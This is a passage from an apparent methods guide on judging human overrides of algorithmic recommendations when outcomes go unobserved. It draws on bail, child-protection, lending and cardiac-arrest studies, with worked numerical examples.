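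The labels "high-skill" and "low-skill" need similar care. Angelova and colleagues call a judge low-skill if there is at least a 90% probability that she does worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise, so a judge with an 85% probability of doing worse counts as high-skill. They label 19 of the 62 judges high-skill, but if only 10% of the 62 truly beat the algorithm, only about six judges do. The high-skill judges also heard fewer cases, about 416 each compared with 696 for the others, which makes it harder for the evidence against a judge to reach the 90% threshold.

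As a group, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's (standard error 0.7), and the low-skill judges had rates 3.5 points higher (standard error 0.5). The researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to score them, so the first figure probably overstates the high-skill judges' advantage.

A judge's override rate didn't predict which skill group she was in, and neither did her experience, sex, race, party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, with a standard error of 12, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so this difference may be due to chance. A court could not use override rates or these characteristics to identify its better judges.

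A judge's leniency can change over time. Angelova and colleagues found that after a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for other defendants was 5.4 points lower (standard error 1.7) for the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Harsh overrides rose by about the same amount. The misconduct rate among released defendants hardly changed, which could mean that the judges chose the extra detentions badly.

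The evidence for that reading is weak, because the change in the misconduct rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. Even if the judges had chosen extremely well, so that 40% of the extra people they detained would have offended, the misconduct rate among the released would have fallen by only about 1.7 points. The study could not have detected an effect that small. The event does show that a stray piece of news can briefly change the number of overrides.

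Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. A judge whose record covers mainly the months before an election will therefore look stricter and more likely to follow the algorithm than she usually is. Adjusting for shift and period removes changes that affect the whole court but not changes in one judge, so the analyst should check that each judge's release rate is stable before treating it as a fixed trait.

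## Experiments that randomise the recommendation or the decision

Judge-leniency designs rely on courts that assign cases to judges effectively at random, and on extrapolation beyond the release rates that judges actually reach. An experimenter can do the random assignment herself. Few courts would let her randomise who goes to jail, but a court may let her randomise which case files include the algorithm's recommendation.

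*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops the statistics for this design and applies them to a bail trial. For each case, a random draw determines whether the judge sees the recommendation. The judge makes every decision, and the court still records outcomes only for the people released. Comparing the two arms shows how judges decide without the algorithm, which an analyst usually can't observe once a court has adopted one.

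### Why the unseen errors cancel

A judge can make two kinds of error. She can release someone who then commits misconduct (D = 1, Y* = 1), which the court records. She can also detain someone who would have behaved (D = 0, Y* = 0), which nobody sees. But everyone who would have behaved is either released or detained, so

P(D = 0, Y* = 0) = P(Y* = 0) − P(D = 1, Y* = 0).

The last term is the share of defendants who went home and caused no trouble, which the court's files contain. The first term on the right, the share of all defendants who would behave if released, is unknown. Because a random draw created the two arms, however, it is the same in both apart from chance. When the analyst subtracts one arm's needless detentions from the other's, it cancels:

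needless detentions with the algorithm − needless detentions without it = P(D = 1, Y* = 0 | without) − P(D = 1, Y* = 0 | with).

Suppose the invented court runs this trial with 1,000 defendants in each arm. The judges who see the recommendation behave as before, releasing 800 people, with 109 cases of misconduct among them. The judges who don't see it release 780, with 125 cases.

| | With the recommendation | Without it |
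|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 780 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 109 | 125 |
| Released and behaved | 691 | 655 |
| Needless detentions, if 831 of each 1,000 would behave | 140 | 176 |
| Needless detentions, if 791 of each 1,000 would behave | 100 | 136 |

The number of needless detentions in each arm depends on the unknown total, but the difference between the arms is 36 whatever that total is. The recommendation also prevented 16 misconduct cases, so it reduced errors by 52 per 1,000 defendants. With arms of this size, the standard error is about 31, so a real court would need more cases before trusting the result.

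An analyst who thinks that one kind of error is worse can give a needless detention a weight w relative to a misconduct case. The change in total harm is then

(1 + w) × (change in misconduct cases per defendant) − w × (change in release rate).

With w = 1, this is 2 × (−1.6) − 2.0 = −5.2 percentage points, the same 52 errors. D'Amour points out that the formula uses only the release rate and the failure rate, which analysts of selective labels already calculate. (One intermediate line in the published article reverses the sign of the difference in needless detentions, but the theorem that follows it is correct.)

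The trial still can't show how many errors either group of judges made. In the table, the judges who saw the recommendation detained 200 people, and either 100 or 140 of those detentions were needless.

### What has to be true

The derivation requires no assumptions about what judges know. The unknown term cancels even if a judge acts on a relative's testimony, a bad mood or the defendant's clothes, because the random draw is unrelated to all of these.

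The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this *single-blinding*, because it holds if defendants don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation. It fails if a judge tells a defendant that the algorithm predicts he will abscond and the warning makes him more careful. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, writes the same condition as Y(t(r)) = Y(t), where r is the recommendation and t is the decision that follows it. Zhou studies *encouragement designs*, in which researchers randomise a nudge because they can't force the treatment on anyone.

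As in the leniency designs, conditions of release can break this link. In the bail trial, judges could add monitoring, drug testing or stay-away orders, and the analysis leaves these conditions out. If the recommendation led to more monitoring, the analyst could mistake the effect of the monitoring for better selection of defendants.

Cases must not affect one another either. A judge who sees recommendations in half of her cases may learn the algorithm's patterns and apply them to the other half, which would make the arms more alike and understate the effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest, partly to make this condition more credible. Predicting the effect of a permanent system from the trial also requires that judges keep responding to recommendations as they did in the trial, and Zhou states this assumption explicitly.

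### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

No arm of the trial lets the algorithm decide. When the algorithm would release someone and the judge detains them, nobody observes what that person would have done if released, whichever arm the case is in. These cases don't cancel out in a comparison of the algorithm's accuracy with the judge's, because the two decisions differ.

A trial with two arms still narrows the range. Suppose each arm includes 800 people the algorithm would release. Without the recommendation, judges released 650 of them, and 94 committed misconduct. With it, judges released 700, of whom 84 committed misconduct and 616 did not. Because the two groups are comparable, between 94 and 184 (800 − 616) people in each would have committed misconduct if all had been released. The recommendation arm alone would have given a range of 84 to 184.

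The analyst can take the larger count of offenders from one arm and the larger count of non-offenders from the other because nobody can be both. She can't add the two counts of offenders, because judges in both arms may have released the same sort of people. D'Amour explains that the resulting range is the narrowest possible without further assumptions, and that it is narrower than one based only on the more lenient arm.

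The trial shows that at least 10 of the 100 defendants in this court whom judges treated more harshly than the algorithm recommended would have offended. The files alone could not rule out zero. The break-even figure is 25, so we still can't tell whether the overrides improved accuracy. Compared with the judges who saw its recommendations, the algorithm could have made anywhere from 150 fewer to 30 more correct decisions per 1,000.

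In general, the range of the difference in harm has a width of

(1 + w) × [P(A = 1) − max P(D = 1, Y* = 1, A = 1) − max P(D = 1, Y* = 0, A = 1)],

where each maximum is the larger of the two arms' figures. The range is narrow when judges release most of the people the algorithm would release. The algorithm doesn't have to be the one used in the trial, because an analyst can calculate what any rule would have recommended in each case and then apply the same bounds.

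### The Dane County bail trial

The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at the first hearing chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

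The researchers counted a signature bond as the lenient decision and cash bail as the strict one, whether or not the defendant paid. Misconduct potential therefore means whether a defendant would commit misconduct if given a signature bond. The published analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final findings.

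| | Judge without the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge with it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge stricter than the PSA | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Judge more lenient than the PSA | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Both choose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Only the departures in the right-hand column are overrides, since the judge saw no recommendation in the other arm. The override rate was 24.5%, and most overrides were lenient. The left-hand column provides a baseline that an ordinary count of overrides lacks. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it 30.1% of the time, so showing it reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

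#### The judge with and without the recommendation

The recommendation made no significant difference to the total error rate, to needless cash bail, or to the share of defendants released on a signature bond and arrested again. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases in both arms, so any improvement could only have come from imposing it on different defendants.

The 2024 preprint of the paper also examines overrides directly. Among cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, it compares how often judges who did and did not see the recommendation gave a signature bond to someone who then stayed out of trouble. This comparison accounts for the judge's ordinary disagreement with the PSA, and it showed no sign that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to override.

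Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but their experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If a quarter of the people given signature bonds were arrested again, the rate for the whole sample, a simple comparison of the two arms has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points for the total error rate. If the recommendation only ever moved the judge towards the PSA, it changed about 5.6% of decisions, and the effect would have been less than two standard errors even if every change had corrected a mistake. A court would need about 24,000 cases to detect an improvement of 2 points.

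The result fits the wider literature. *Man and machine* concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

#### The PSA without the judge

The PSA was stricter than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases. Following its recommendations in every case would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The difference in new arrests among those released was generally not significant.

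A rough calculation from the first arm shows where this comes from. Following the PSA in all 943 of those cases would have meant cash bail for the 195 people to whom the judge was more lenient and a signature bond for the 89 to whom she was stricter. Suppose that 30% of the 195, or 59 people, were arrested again. Following the PSA would have prevented those 59 arrests but led to 136 needless cash-bail orders. We don't know how many of the 89 would have been arrested on a signature bond. If none would have been, following the PSA would have avoided 89 needless orders, so the total would have been 47 higher than under the judge's decisions. If all would have been, it would have avoided no needless orders among the 89 and added 89 arrests.

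Needless orders therefore rise in every case, by between 47 and 136. But the change in total errors runs from 12 fewer to 166 more, so the comparison is unsettled if both kinds of error are weighted equally. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. With new arrests as the outcome, they could conclude that the judge was better only if a needless cash-bail order was treated as at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest. No value of this weight between 0.01 and 100 favoured the PSA.

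The abstract's claim that replacing the judge gives "worse classification performance" is stronger than the result for new arrests in the whole sample supports. It is well supported for non-white defendants, for whom the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher. In the preprint, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court and only 0.35 for violent arrests. Only 5% of the sample had a violent arrest, so nearly every cash-bail order counts as needless by that measure, and a stricter rule will almost automatically look worse.

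The researchers also applied the method to a rule that was never used in the trial. They gave the language model Llama 3 the PSA's inputs for each defendant and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more needless cash-bail decisions in every subgroup. Because the test covers one model and one prompt, it is better evidence that the method works for any algorithm than it is of how newer models would decide.

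The best rules found were to show or follow the PSA only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. Showing the PSA selectively reduced the total error rate by only about 1 percentage point, and the guaranteed gain from following it selectively was only 0.4 points.

### Two courts with opposite verdicts

Using the leniency design, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic court did worse than the algorithm. In Dane County, the judge did at least as well as the algorithm on most measures. Both results could be right, because the studies compared people and algorithms in different ways.

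The biggest difference between the two comparisons is the release rate. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA at its own, much stricter cutoff. The invented figures below show how an algorithm can do better than judges in one comparison and worse in the other. Of 1,000 defendants, 250 would offend if released.

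| | Released | Misconduct cases | Rate among those released | Needless detentions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 750 | 150 | 20.0% | 150 | 300 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 750 | 140 | 18.7% | 140 | 280 |
| Algorithm at its own cutoff | 650 | 115 | 17.7% | 215 | 330 |

This algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge does but detains too many of them if both types of error count equally. An analyst could use the Dane County data to test the PSA at the judge's detention rate. The issue hardly arises in the mid-Atlantic city, because the judges and the algorithm released similar shares of defendants.

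The two measures also count errors differently. The preprint calls the misconduct rate among released defendants, which Angelova and colleagues use, the false negative rate. But the preprint's own definition of that rate divides by everyone who would have offended, including those in jail, whom the misconduct rate leaves out.

The two studies also define outcomes and decisions differently. The main Dane County analysis counts new arrests but not missed court dates, and it treats every cash-bail order as strict. The mid-Atlantic study counts defendants who paid bail as released. An order that the defendant pays the same afternoon can therefore count as needlessly strict in the Dane County analysis and as a correct release in the mid-Atlantic study.

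The bail trial also evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2026) note in *Better Together?*. If 10% of judges in a court beat the algorithm, as in the mid-Atlantic estimate, finding one elsewhere who does isn't surprising. The judges and algorithms may also have differed in quality between the two places, but neither study can show whether they did.

The Wisconsin study supports weaker conclusions about the algorithm but needs fewer assumptions, because it uses random assignment instead of an extrapolated line. An analyst who doubts the extrapolation should give the study more weight on the narrow question of whether this judge decided better with the recommendation than without it.

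### A field experiment in child protection

Grimon and Mills ran a larger experiment at a child-protection agency in Colorado from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could look up each child's score from 1 to 20, an algorithm's prediction of whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. For the other families, the screen showed no score. About 170 workers took part, and the analysis covers 4,681 children.

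Teams first heard the full allegation, which the algorithm doesn't use. They could then choose whether to consult the score, and their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, whether or not the team looked at the score, so that workers' choices about when to look couldn't distort the comparison.

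The researchers randomised families, and a family reported again kept its original assignment. Most families in such systems are reported repeatedly. If the researchers had randomised again at each report, many control families would eventually have been discussed with a score, and the difference between the arms would have shrunk.

#### Harm to children

The experiment avoids the missing-finding problem by using statewide hospital records, which exist for children whom the agency investigated and for those it did not. The *harm index* averages six standardised measures:

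- emergency, urgent and trauma admissions
- admissions with an injury
- avoidable emergency visits
- visits linked to drugs or alcohol
- admissions with a diagnosis of maltreatment
- visits for assault or self-harm

Access to the algorithm lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For scale, children whom the agency removed from their homes during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13 (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%.

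This evidence of a benefit is encouraging but fragile. All six measures moved in the right direction, though none was individually significant at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills preregistered the six measures, but not the way of combining them or the result for the worst 1%. When they instead counted distinct hospital visits in the index's categories, the decrease was 13% (p = 0.10). Reassuringly, outcomes were similar to the control group's for the 11% of treatment-group children whose workers tried to see a score but couldn't because of a temporary fault.

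The condition that the recommendation acts only through the decision is plausible here. Investigators didn't see the score when they visited families, and Grimon and Mills found no marked change in how investigators behaved. The teams also investigated about 30% of families in each arm, so any benefit probably came from choosing families better.

The result is better evidence about the joint decisions of workers and algorithm than about individual overrides. Teams with access to the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often than teams without it. Counting each uninvestigated high score as a lenient override would have shown many overrides and no change in their frequency, although children's outcomes seem to have improved. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score prompted workers to ask what had changed in a family, or whether another visit would help. Of the children with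 the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year.

#### Workers against the algorithm alone

The agency could not lawfully or practically let the algorithm decide, so Grimon and Mills used two exercises to estimate how well it would have done. One bounds the results of an algorithm acting without human oversight. The other tests whether workers should have relied slightly more on the score, as they would under a rule requiring an investigation above a certain score. In both, they conclude that workers using the algorithm probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, on children's safety and on fairness between groups.

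These conclusions are less certain than the main result because the random draw determined who saw a score, not whom the agency investigated. Hospital records show what happened to every child under the decision the team made, but not under the opposite one. Suppose an algorithm investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. Since the teams' decisions were nearly unrelated to the score, the teams and the algorithm would both investigate about 9% of children and both screen out about 49%. For the other 42%, the algorithm's decision would differ from the team's.

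The team screened out half of the children in that 42%, so their missing outcome is what would have happened with an investigation. The other half were investigated, so their missing outcome is what would have happened without one. In bail, outcomes would have to be filled in for only one side of the disagreement. A range that allowed any outcome for 42% of children would be too wide to show which system was better, so any conclusion about the algorithm alone has to depend on assumptions about how much investigations help.

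Relying slightly more on the score raises a smaller problem, because it changes the decision for fewer children. It is still unknown how much high-scoring children whom teams had screened out would benefit from an investigation. A high score isn't enough to establish this, because the algorithm predicts removal from the home, not how much a visit would help. The finding that the threshold wouldn't improve matters applies to modest changes, and a rule that overrode workers for a large share of children could have quite different effects.

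### Randomising the decision itself

An institution could observe some of the missing outcomes by randomising some of its decisions. A lender might approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see who repays. The loan officer's private information doesn't bias the estimate, because it has no influence on which of the refused applicants get a loan.

Which applicants a lender should approve at random depends on the question. Approving a random share of the applicants who scored below the cutoff and were also refused by officers tests whether the cutoff is too strict. To measure harsh overrides, the lender has to draw from applicants above the cutoff whom an officer refused. The officer must record the refusal before the draw, and the staff who collect repayments should not know which loans were approved through the draw.

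#### Cost and sample size

Suppose a lender loses $3,000 on each default and earns $400 on each loan that is repaid. It breaks even when 11.8% of borrowers default, so an officer's refusals increase its profit if more than 11.8% of the refused applicants would have defaulted.

| True default rate among refused applicants | Loans needed to tell it from 11.8% | Expected loss per loan | Expected total loss |
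|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 100 | $280 | about $28,000 |
| 15% | about 500 | $110 | about $55,000 |
| 13% | about 3,100 | $42 | about $130,000 |

The second column gives the number of loans needed to put the true default rate two standard errors from the break-even rate. With that many loans, the experiment would still miss the difference by chance about half the time, so a careful lender would plan for about twice as many. When the true rate is close to break-even, the experiment needs many more loans but loses less on each one. If the officers are wrong and the refused applicants default less often than 11.8%, the experiment makes money while it runs.

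The lender can reduce its losses by approving more applicants near the cutoff and fewer far below it. If it randomly approves 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, each approved applicant represents 10 people in the first group and 100 in the second. The lender knows these weights exactly because it chose the probabilities, but a single default in the second group counts as 100.

If an applicant turns down an approved loan, the experiment also cannot show whether they would have repaid it. Those who accept may be the ones no other lender wanted, so the estimate describes people who take the offer rather than everyone the officer refused.

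#### Ethical limits

A borrower who defaults may be left with debts and a damaged credit record, so a lender should set a risk limit above which it never approves anyone at random. Randomly refusing good applicants is harder to justify, and a lender studying overrides doesn't need to do it, because it already has repayment data for the loans its officers approved.

In bail, a lottery that detained people would be indefensible. A lottery that released some of those whom judges had decided to detain would expose the public to risks that a judge had found too high, and a judge who expects a defendant to abscond could hardly release him because of a draw. The lottery might also be uninformative. If the invented court released a random 20 of its 100 harshly overridden defendants, it would expect about 4 to offend, and the estimate for all 100 could easily fall anywhere from 4 to 36. That range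 includes the break-even figure of 25, so the court would have taken the risk without learning whether the overrides helped.

A child-protection agency could obtain findings for lenient overrides by investigating a small random share of the reports that its workers screened out against the tool's advice. Grimon and Mills point out that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and that agencies lack the capacity to visit every family. The opposite experiment, ignoring a random share of the reports that workers want to investigate, could leave a child in danger.

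For these reasons, randomising the recommendation is usually more acceptable than randomising the decision, since a person still decides every case. Zhou cites the same reasoning from research on public benefits, where evaluators should neither force people into a programme nor deny it to those who are eligible, and so randomise encouragement to take part instead. However, the outcomes of harsh overrides stay hidden, and the experiment can only narrow the range of what they might have been.

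## Other evidence on unseen outcomes: outside records, expert review and known score errors

Many institutions won't randomise their decisions, or even their recommendations, but they may still have other evidence about overrides. A hospital records a child's injury whether or not the child-protection agency visited the family. Experts can read a case file and estimate what would have happened under the other decision. When an agency discovers that its tool displayed wrong scores, an analyst can check whether staff overrode those scores more often than correct ones. These methods measure something close to accuracy, because none of them recovers the missing outcome.

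### Hospital records

Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020), in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, linked Allegheny County's child-protection data to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They wanted to know whether children the county's tool scores as high-risk also go to the hospital more often. Their data cover 47,305 children reported by callers between April 2010 and May 2016.

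| Children with a hospital visit, per 100 | Highest-scoring 5% | Lowest-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A check on whether high-scoring children simply use the hospital more found no link between the score and visits for cancer, which abuse doesn't cause. This is good evidence that the tool, which predicts what the agency will do, also identifies children at risk of physical harm.

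The study tests the score, not the workers, but an analyst could use the same records to examine lenient overrides, for example by comparing the high-scoring and low-scoring children whom workers screened out. If the high-scoring group has an equally low injury rate, the workers probably picked out the safe families. If 12 in 100 of the high-scoring children are injured but only 5 in 100 of the low-scoring children are, the workers missed much of the extra risk.

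Neither group was investigated, so the difference between them can't come from an investigation. The comparison is useful because screening out usually changes little in a family's life. Grimon and Mills note that screened-out families in their Colorado county often never learn they were reported, although in some cases the agency sends a visitor, offers voluntary services or involves the police.

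A comparison of the overrides with high-scoring children whom workers investigated is harder to interpret. If both groups have 12 injuries per 100, the workers may have chosen at random and the visits may have done nothing. Or the investigated children may have been at higher risk, with 18 injuries per 100 expected without the visits, and the visits prevented a third of those injuries.

#### Harm that never reaches a hospital

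Many maltreated children have no injury on record. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants* used data from the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes and found that 70% of the children studied had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. Most injuries also have other causes. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) covered 260,294 admissions of under-fives to English hospitals for a fracture or a head or neck injury. The hospitals' codes linked only 3.2% of them to maltreatment, though doctors may have missed some cases.

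Both problems make real differences look smaller. Suppose 30% of maltreated children and 5% of other children have an injury on record within a year. If 20% of the children in one group and 10% in another are maltreated, then 10% of the first group and 7.5% of the second will have a recorded injury. The first group has twice as much maltreatment but only a third more recorded injuries. An analyst would need about 1,000 children in each group to put that difference two standard errors from zero, compared with about 100 if she could observe maltreatment directly.

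Medical records are even less suitable for judging a single override. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that predicts maltreatment from the insurance claims of children aged ten and under. The model flagged 98.5% of the maltreated children, but it also flagged 90.5% of the others. An analyst who used it to judge screen-outs would mark nearly all of them as mistakes.

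The data can also have gaps. The Allegheny link was made only once and covered one hospital. An injured child whose parents took her to a different hospital, or whose family moved away, would appear uninjured. Grimon and Mills avoided part of this problem by using statewide records.

### Later reports to the hotline

Records of later calls about the same child are easier to obtain because the agency already has them. But in the Colorado county, three-quarters of reports come from people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers, police officers and medical staff, and a toddler may not see any of them.

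The worker's decision can also affect whether a second call comes. An investigation may bring a family into contact with more professionals, who then report things that nobody would have seen in a screened-out family. The investigated family then looks worse on this measure even if both sets of parents behave the same way. A neighbour whose first call led to nothing may not call again, which makes the screened-out family look better.

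Grimon and Mills calculate from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that most children whom an agency confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that the agency had not investigated. This shows that screening out is sometimes a serious mistake, but not how often. Suppose a county confirms 1,000 first-time victims and had earlier screened out 550 of them. If it screened out 20,000 children in total, the 550 are fewer than 3% of its screen-outs. An analyst of overrides needs the percentage of screened-out children who were later confirmed as victims, calculated only for those the tool recommended investigating.

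### Loans from another lender

A lender can buy credit-bureau records to find out whether applicants it refused borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Suppose its officers refused 1,000 applicants whom the scoring system would have approved, and 400 of them soon got a similar loan from another lender. Of those 400, 32 (8%) defaulted. If the lender breaks even at a default rate of 11.8%, as in the lending experiment above, refusing these 400 was on average a mistake.

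The other 600 have no comparable loan on record. Some may have stopped wanting one, and some may have borrowed from a lender that doesn't report to the bureau. Other lenders may have turned the rest down, perhaps for the same reasons as the officer. If more than 14.3% of the 600 would have defaulted, the default rate for all 1,000 would be above 11.8%, and the refusals would have made money overall. We can't tell from the bureau's records whether that many would have defaulted, but the records reduce the number of unknown outcomes from 1,000 to 600.

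The refusal may also have changed how the 400 behaved. If the second lender charged a higher rate, some borrowers may have defaulted because of the extra cost. If that caused a quarter of the 32 defaults, the first lender would have seen 24, and the default rate among the 600 would have to be above 15.7% to justify the refusals. A smaller second loan would bias the comparison in the other direction. The analyst can keep only loans of similar size, length and price, but then has fewer applicants to study.

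### Asking experts what would have happened

When no outside record exists, experts can review each case and estimate the missing outcome. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) did this for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. No algorithm made a recommendation in these cases, but withdrawing life support hides whether the patient would have recovered, just as a harsh override hides the outcome.

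The study included 2,391 patients at one US medical centre. For 1,431 of them, the chance of recovery was uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these patients because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and earlier decisions might have limited their treatment.

Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 international experts. Each had to have done at least two of three things: treated more than 150 such patients, published more than three papers on the subject in the previous three years, or played a leading role in a large trial. The experts met by video in groups of three or four. They saw an anonymised summary of each case with the original brain scans and recordings, and could question a presenter who had the full medical record.

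Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued. The scale had seven steps, from no chance to more than 50%. The review produced 4,381 estimates and took the experts 1,032 hours, or about 43 minutes per patient.

| Threshold for the chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts on both sides | All experts at or above it |
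|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 patients (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

The experts largely agreed that few of these patients had a good chance, but they often disagreed about whether a patient's chance was negligible or a few per cent. That difference can matter to a family deciding whether to continue treatment. In 19% of cases, the experts' estimates for the same patient were at least three steps apart.

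Elmer and colleagues emphasise that for 64% of the patients, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. That figure depends partly on the size of the panel, so the table is a better guide to what the experts thought. If each expert independently had a 20% chance of giving such a rating, a panel of three would include at least one such rating 49% of the time, and a panel of ten 89% of the time.

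The experts' estimates still narrow the worst-case range. Without them, the share of all 2,391 patients who recovered or could have recovered could be anywhere from 26% to 86%. If we generously assume a 10% chance of recovery for the 1,228 patients whom all the experts rated below that, and a 50% chance for the other 203 with unseen outcomes, about 224 more patients would have recovered. That would bring the total to about 35%, provided that the experts' estimates are roughly right.

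#### What the estimates changed in evaluation

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses these reviews to evaluate models that predict recovery. Its cohort has 1,068 patients with a known outcome and 1,429 without one. Researchers usually test such models only on patients with known outcomes. The paper tests each model on both groups separately, using the average of three to five expert estimates for each patient without a known outcome.

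| How the model was trained | Ranking accuracy, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from the experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Neural network, moderate pull towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network, strong pull towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |
| Decision trees, using the experts' average | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
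| Decision trees, assuming no unknown patient would have recovered | 0.873 | 0.193 | 14 points |

The neural networks have almost identical ranking accuracy, the measure used in the electrocardiogram study, so that measure alone would not distinguish them. But for patients whose outcomes were unknown, the network trained only on known outcomes gave chances of recovery that differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points. A hospital using it might think that doctors were giving up on many patients who would have recovered.

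The network closest to the experts is not the best one either. About 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, so a model that gave every patient a 68% chance would have a squared error of about 0.218. The strongly adjusted network's error is much higher than that, and the moderately adjusted network's is slightly higher. The paper presents the choice between models as a trade-off.

Almost any model that predicts low chances of recovery will also agree well with the experts, because most of their ratings were 1% or less. Assuming that no patient with an unknown outcome would have recovered brought the decision trees closer to the experts than training on the experts' own estimates did. The paper cautions that a closer match to the experts doesn't mean that a model predicts the true chances.

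The same uncertainty would affect a verdict on overrides. In the invented court, the 100 harsh overrides break even if the defendants' average risk is 25%. A panel that estimated this risk at 20% would find the overrides slightly harmful, while one that estimated it at 30% would find them helpful. The panel's average estimate would have to be accurate to within a few points, and nobody could check whether it was because these defendants' outcomes are missing.

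### Rating the decision instead of the outcome

Prescribing software warns a doctor when, for example, a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. The doctor can override the alert and prescribe the drug. Hospital review panels, typically made up of pharmacists and doctors, then read the patient's chart and use written criteria to rate the override as appropriate or inappropriate. They usually judge whether the doctor had good grounds at the time, so they don't need to estimate what would have happened if the doctor had followed the alert.

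Expert review of how doctors decided to override an alert can be more informative than the patient's outcome, even when the chart records the outcome. Suppose a drug interaction injures one patient in 200. If doctors carelessly override 100 alerts about it, there is a 61% chance that no patient is hurt, in which case the outcomes would give no sign of a problem. Reviewers could still find that nobody had checked the patients' kidney function.

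Doctors can have a high share of appropriate overrides without using the alerts well, because the software may warn about too many harmless combinations. Suppose doctors override 90 of 100 alerts, and the panel rates 81 of the 90 overrides, or 90%, as appropriate. If the panel also rates 9 of the 10 alerts that doctors obeyed as unnecessary, the doctors were no better than chance at telling good alerts from bad ones. Reviewers should therefore also rate a sample of cases where the human followed the software.

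Reviewers can often agree by chance. If two reviewers each rate 90% of overrides as appropriate, they will agree on about 82% of cases even if they assign their ratings at random. A panel should report how far its agreement exceeds the level expected by chance.

### Hindsight, shared errors and favouring the human

Knowing how a case ended may make the ending seem predictable. Elmer and colleagues' experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. As a check, the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered and hid this outcome from the experts. The typical estimate for these patients was the highest on the scale, and none was below the 25–50% category.

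This is reassuring, but the test was probably easy. The experts saw information up to the patient's discharge, by which time signs of recovery may have been obvious, and the test included no patients with known bad outcomes. A stricter check would include patients with known good outcomes and patients with known bad ones, and would end each file at the moment of the decision. Bail reviewers would also need files that end before the judge's order, because a list of later court appearances would reveal that the judge had released the defendant.

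Experts can also agree with one another and be wrong. Elmer and colleagues point out that their reviewers had learned to predict recovery without proper feedback, since a patient's death after life support is withdrawn always seems to confirm a poor prognosis. Former judges on a bail panel would have the same problem, because they never saw what the people they detained would have done if released. Treating experts' consistent decisions as outcomes carries the same risk. When the researchers showed the experts 34 cases again at least a year later, the typical answer didn't change, but that doesn't show the answers were right.

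Reviewers may also side with the human. They often belong to the same profession, and the person they are judging may have written the file after deciding. In the cardiac arrest study, experts who worked at the treating hospital gave slightly lower chances of recovery than outsiders did, which was closer to the view their colleagues had acted on. Elmer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that outsiders knew the hospital less well and were less certain.

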